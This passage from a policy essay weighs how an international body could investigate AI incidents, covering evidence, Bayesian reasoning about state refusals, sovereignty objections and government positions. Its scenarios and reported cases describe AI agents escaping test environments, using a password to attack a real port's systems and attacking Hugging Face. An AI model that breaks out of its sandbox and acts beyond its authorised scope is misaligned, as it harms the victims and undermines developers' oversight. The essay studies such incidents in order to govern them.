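If A cooperates, the investigators find 12,152 of the port's 12,400 requests in the laboratory's logs. They trace the other 248 to the port's own nightly maintenance script. The transcripts show that the laboratory had told the agents to attack a copy of the port's software, and that the copy contained a working password for the real system.

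The investigators look for the cause by running the frozen model 300 times on the original test and 300 times on a version with an easier task. The model leaves the test environment in 42 runs of the original test (14%) and 2 runs of the easier version (0.7%), so the difficulty of the task was an important cause. The investigators would need the training records to explain why the model reacts this way to a hard task.

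### What B's own evidence can establish

If A refuses, the body still has the port's logs, the records from C and the employee's account.

| Question | A cooperates | A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone attack the port? | Yes | Yes, with the same confidence |
| Was an AI agent involved? | Yes, from the transcripts | Probably, from the way the intruder worked and the employee's account |
| Which laboratory ran it? | Confirmed by the matching logs | Likely, from the server name and the employee's account |
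| What were its instructions? | Known | Unknown |
| Why did it attack the real port? | Partly known | Unknown |
| Could it happen again? | Depends on whether the laboratory changes its tests and its training | Unknown, so B has to assume that it could |

The refusal is some evidence against A, but it may be weaker than it looks. Suppose that before examining the port's logs, investigators think there is a 30% chance that the laboratory was responsible. They think the server name would appear in the logs in 50% of cases where the laboratory was responsible, and in 5% of cases where someone else was, perhaps someone trying to frame it. The name is therefore ten times as likely to appear if the laboratory was responsible, so finding it raises the odds from 3:7 to 30:7, or a probability of about 81%.

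Then A refuses to cooperate. Suppose governments refuse 60% of the time when their laboratory is responsible and 30% of the time when it is not, because innocent laboratories have secrets too. The refusal doubles the 4.3 to 1 odds that A's laboratory is responsible, which raises the probability to 90%. If A had agreed in advance to accept inspections, a government with an innocent laboratory might refuse only 10% of the time. The same refusal would then multiply the original odds by six and raise the probability to 96%. The percentages are made up, but they show an advantage of agreeing on access beforehand. Even when a state breaks the agreement, other states learn more from its refusal.

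A probability of 90% may be enough for B to protect itself, though not to demand compensation in court. At the summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed with an interviewer that an AI laboratory should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to switch off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica. Cutting off the models would put commercial pressure on the laboratory, but it would not keep out an escaped agent that connects from abroad, so B would still have to change the port's passwords and fix its backups.

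### Objections and replies

A government in A's position would probably object that the inquiry threatens its sovereignty and its military secrets. It can limit the threat to its sovereignty by consenting in advance to a defined procedure, as states have done for chemical inspections. Military secrets are harder to protect, because armed forces may use the same general-purpose models as everybody else. The UN's advisory body made a related point about ICAO, that governments can't separate civil from military AI as easily as they can civil from military aircraft.

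A treaty could exempt military operations, as the UN's scientific panel does. The exemption should depend on what the agent was doing, not on which model it used, or it might cover every leading laboratory. The body would be unable to investigate cases like the Minab strike, which is a serious loss, but any major military power would probably refuse to join without the exemption. A state that claims the exemption could still let its own cleared officials run the log comparison while the body's staff watch.

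Developers will worry more about the theft of model weights. The first five powers do not require access to the weights, so for these the worry justifies careful security but not refusal. For the sixth, the model can stay on the developer's own computers. The logs may be the greater risk in practice, because they can contain passwords and data that the agent stole from the victim.

An investigating body might also discourage companies from reporting their own incidents. Participants in The Future Society's meeting saw no perfect answer. They thought that punitive rules discourage disclosure, mandatory rules can produce reports written only to satisfy the rule, and voluntary systems miss serious harm. Aviation partly solves this by separating investigation from blame. An AI body could similarly keep staff interviews out of court but let judges see the logs. Even then, if Barbados can sue a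 laboratory over a hacked bank, the laboratory's lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. The body would then rely more on victims and employees, who can report an incident whether or not the company wants them to.

Political misuse is a more serious danger. A government could file repeated complaints to learn about a rival's laboratories, or stage an attack with a rival's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A token-by-token test might then correctly identify the model but lead investigators to the wrong culprit. The developer would have no transcript, so investigators would need records from whoever ran the model.

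The body could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each step. A rumour would be enough for a question, but a mission would require something like the server name in the port's logs. The body should also disclose its grounds. Perez notes that the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". A laboratory under investigation could reasonably ask the body for the same kind of process.

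Skilled investigators are scarce. According to The Future Society's summary, the national AI safety institutes have the most expertise but no enforcement power, which belongs to regulators who lack that expertise. An international body could keep a small permanent staff and call on experts from the institutes, much as the UN Secretary-General does to investigate reports of chemical attacks.

The workload might be manageable at first. If one in fifty of the 362 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025 needed a full investigation, the body would have about seven a year. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in the Hugging Face case, so seven similar investigations would need about $2.8 million worth. Finding investigators without ties to the laboratory could be harder than paying for the computing.

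The hardest objection to answer is that the leading developers are in the United States and China. If both countries stay out, no treaty among other states can compel a laboratory in either one to open its records. But other governments control access to their own markets, which these companies want. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of his Paris declaration on AI safety before entering a market. Mottley wants the ability to cut off a model to be a condition of sale.

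Governments could likewise write the first four powers into their contracts for AI services, so that a supplier would have to preserve records and answer questions after an incident. Barbados has little leverage on its own, but a group that included the EU would have a lot. These contracts would not bind a laboratory that sells nothing abroad, and the United States might retaliate.

### Would governments agree?

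The US government opposes anything that resembles an international regulator. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a Security Council meeting on 23 September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration's executive order on AI expressly does not authorise mandatory approval of new models. Also in September, President Trump hosted leading executives, who signed a deal that relies mostly on companies regulating themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

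According to the Center on International Cooperation, China took the opposite position from the United States at the Security Council meeting. In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But a country can support an international organisation without supporting inspections. China is a WHO member and still rejected the agency's plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan.

The two governments have nevertheless made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". They may be willing to tell each other things they would not tell an international body. That could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between them, but the port in state B would gain nothing unless they also shared the information with its government.

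The EU is the most favourable of the three. In September the European Commission and the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also wanted shared incident reporting (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The EU can already compel evidence from developers that sell models there, but to be of much use to an international body, it would have to change its confidentiality rules so it could share some of that evidence.

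A smaller group went into more detail in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. They agreed on the value of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Their only commitment on an institution was to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

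The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement powers. The complaint is fair, because the text gives nobody a right to have questions answered. But it contains two commitments that investigators could use. Governments promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, which would help with the first of the seven powers. Developers promised to be able to shut down models even during training and internal use, so they accepted that the declaration covers unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

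The companies' signatures may matter more than those of the missing governments. In September the heads of major AI firms pleaded with the UN to regulate their technology, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could agree by contract to answer an international body's questions, preserve their records and provide documents, without waiting for a treaty. The nine governments could set up such a body as an informal organisation. The UN's advisory body points to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering without a treaty and relies on the reputational damage that countries suffer if they do not comply.

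A voluntary arrangement like this would probably work for the first four powers and for some missions. The US government could still stop a laboratory from showing a model to foreigners, as it briefly did in June. A company could also withdraw when it risked large lawsuits over an incident, which is when other countries would most want its records. If the agreement allowed the body to publish the withdrawal, those countries would at least know which questions the company had left unanswered.
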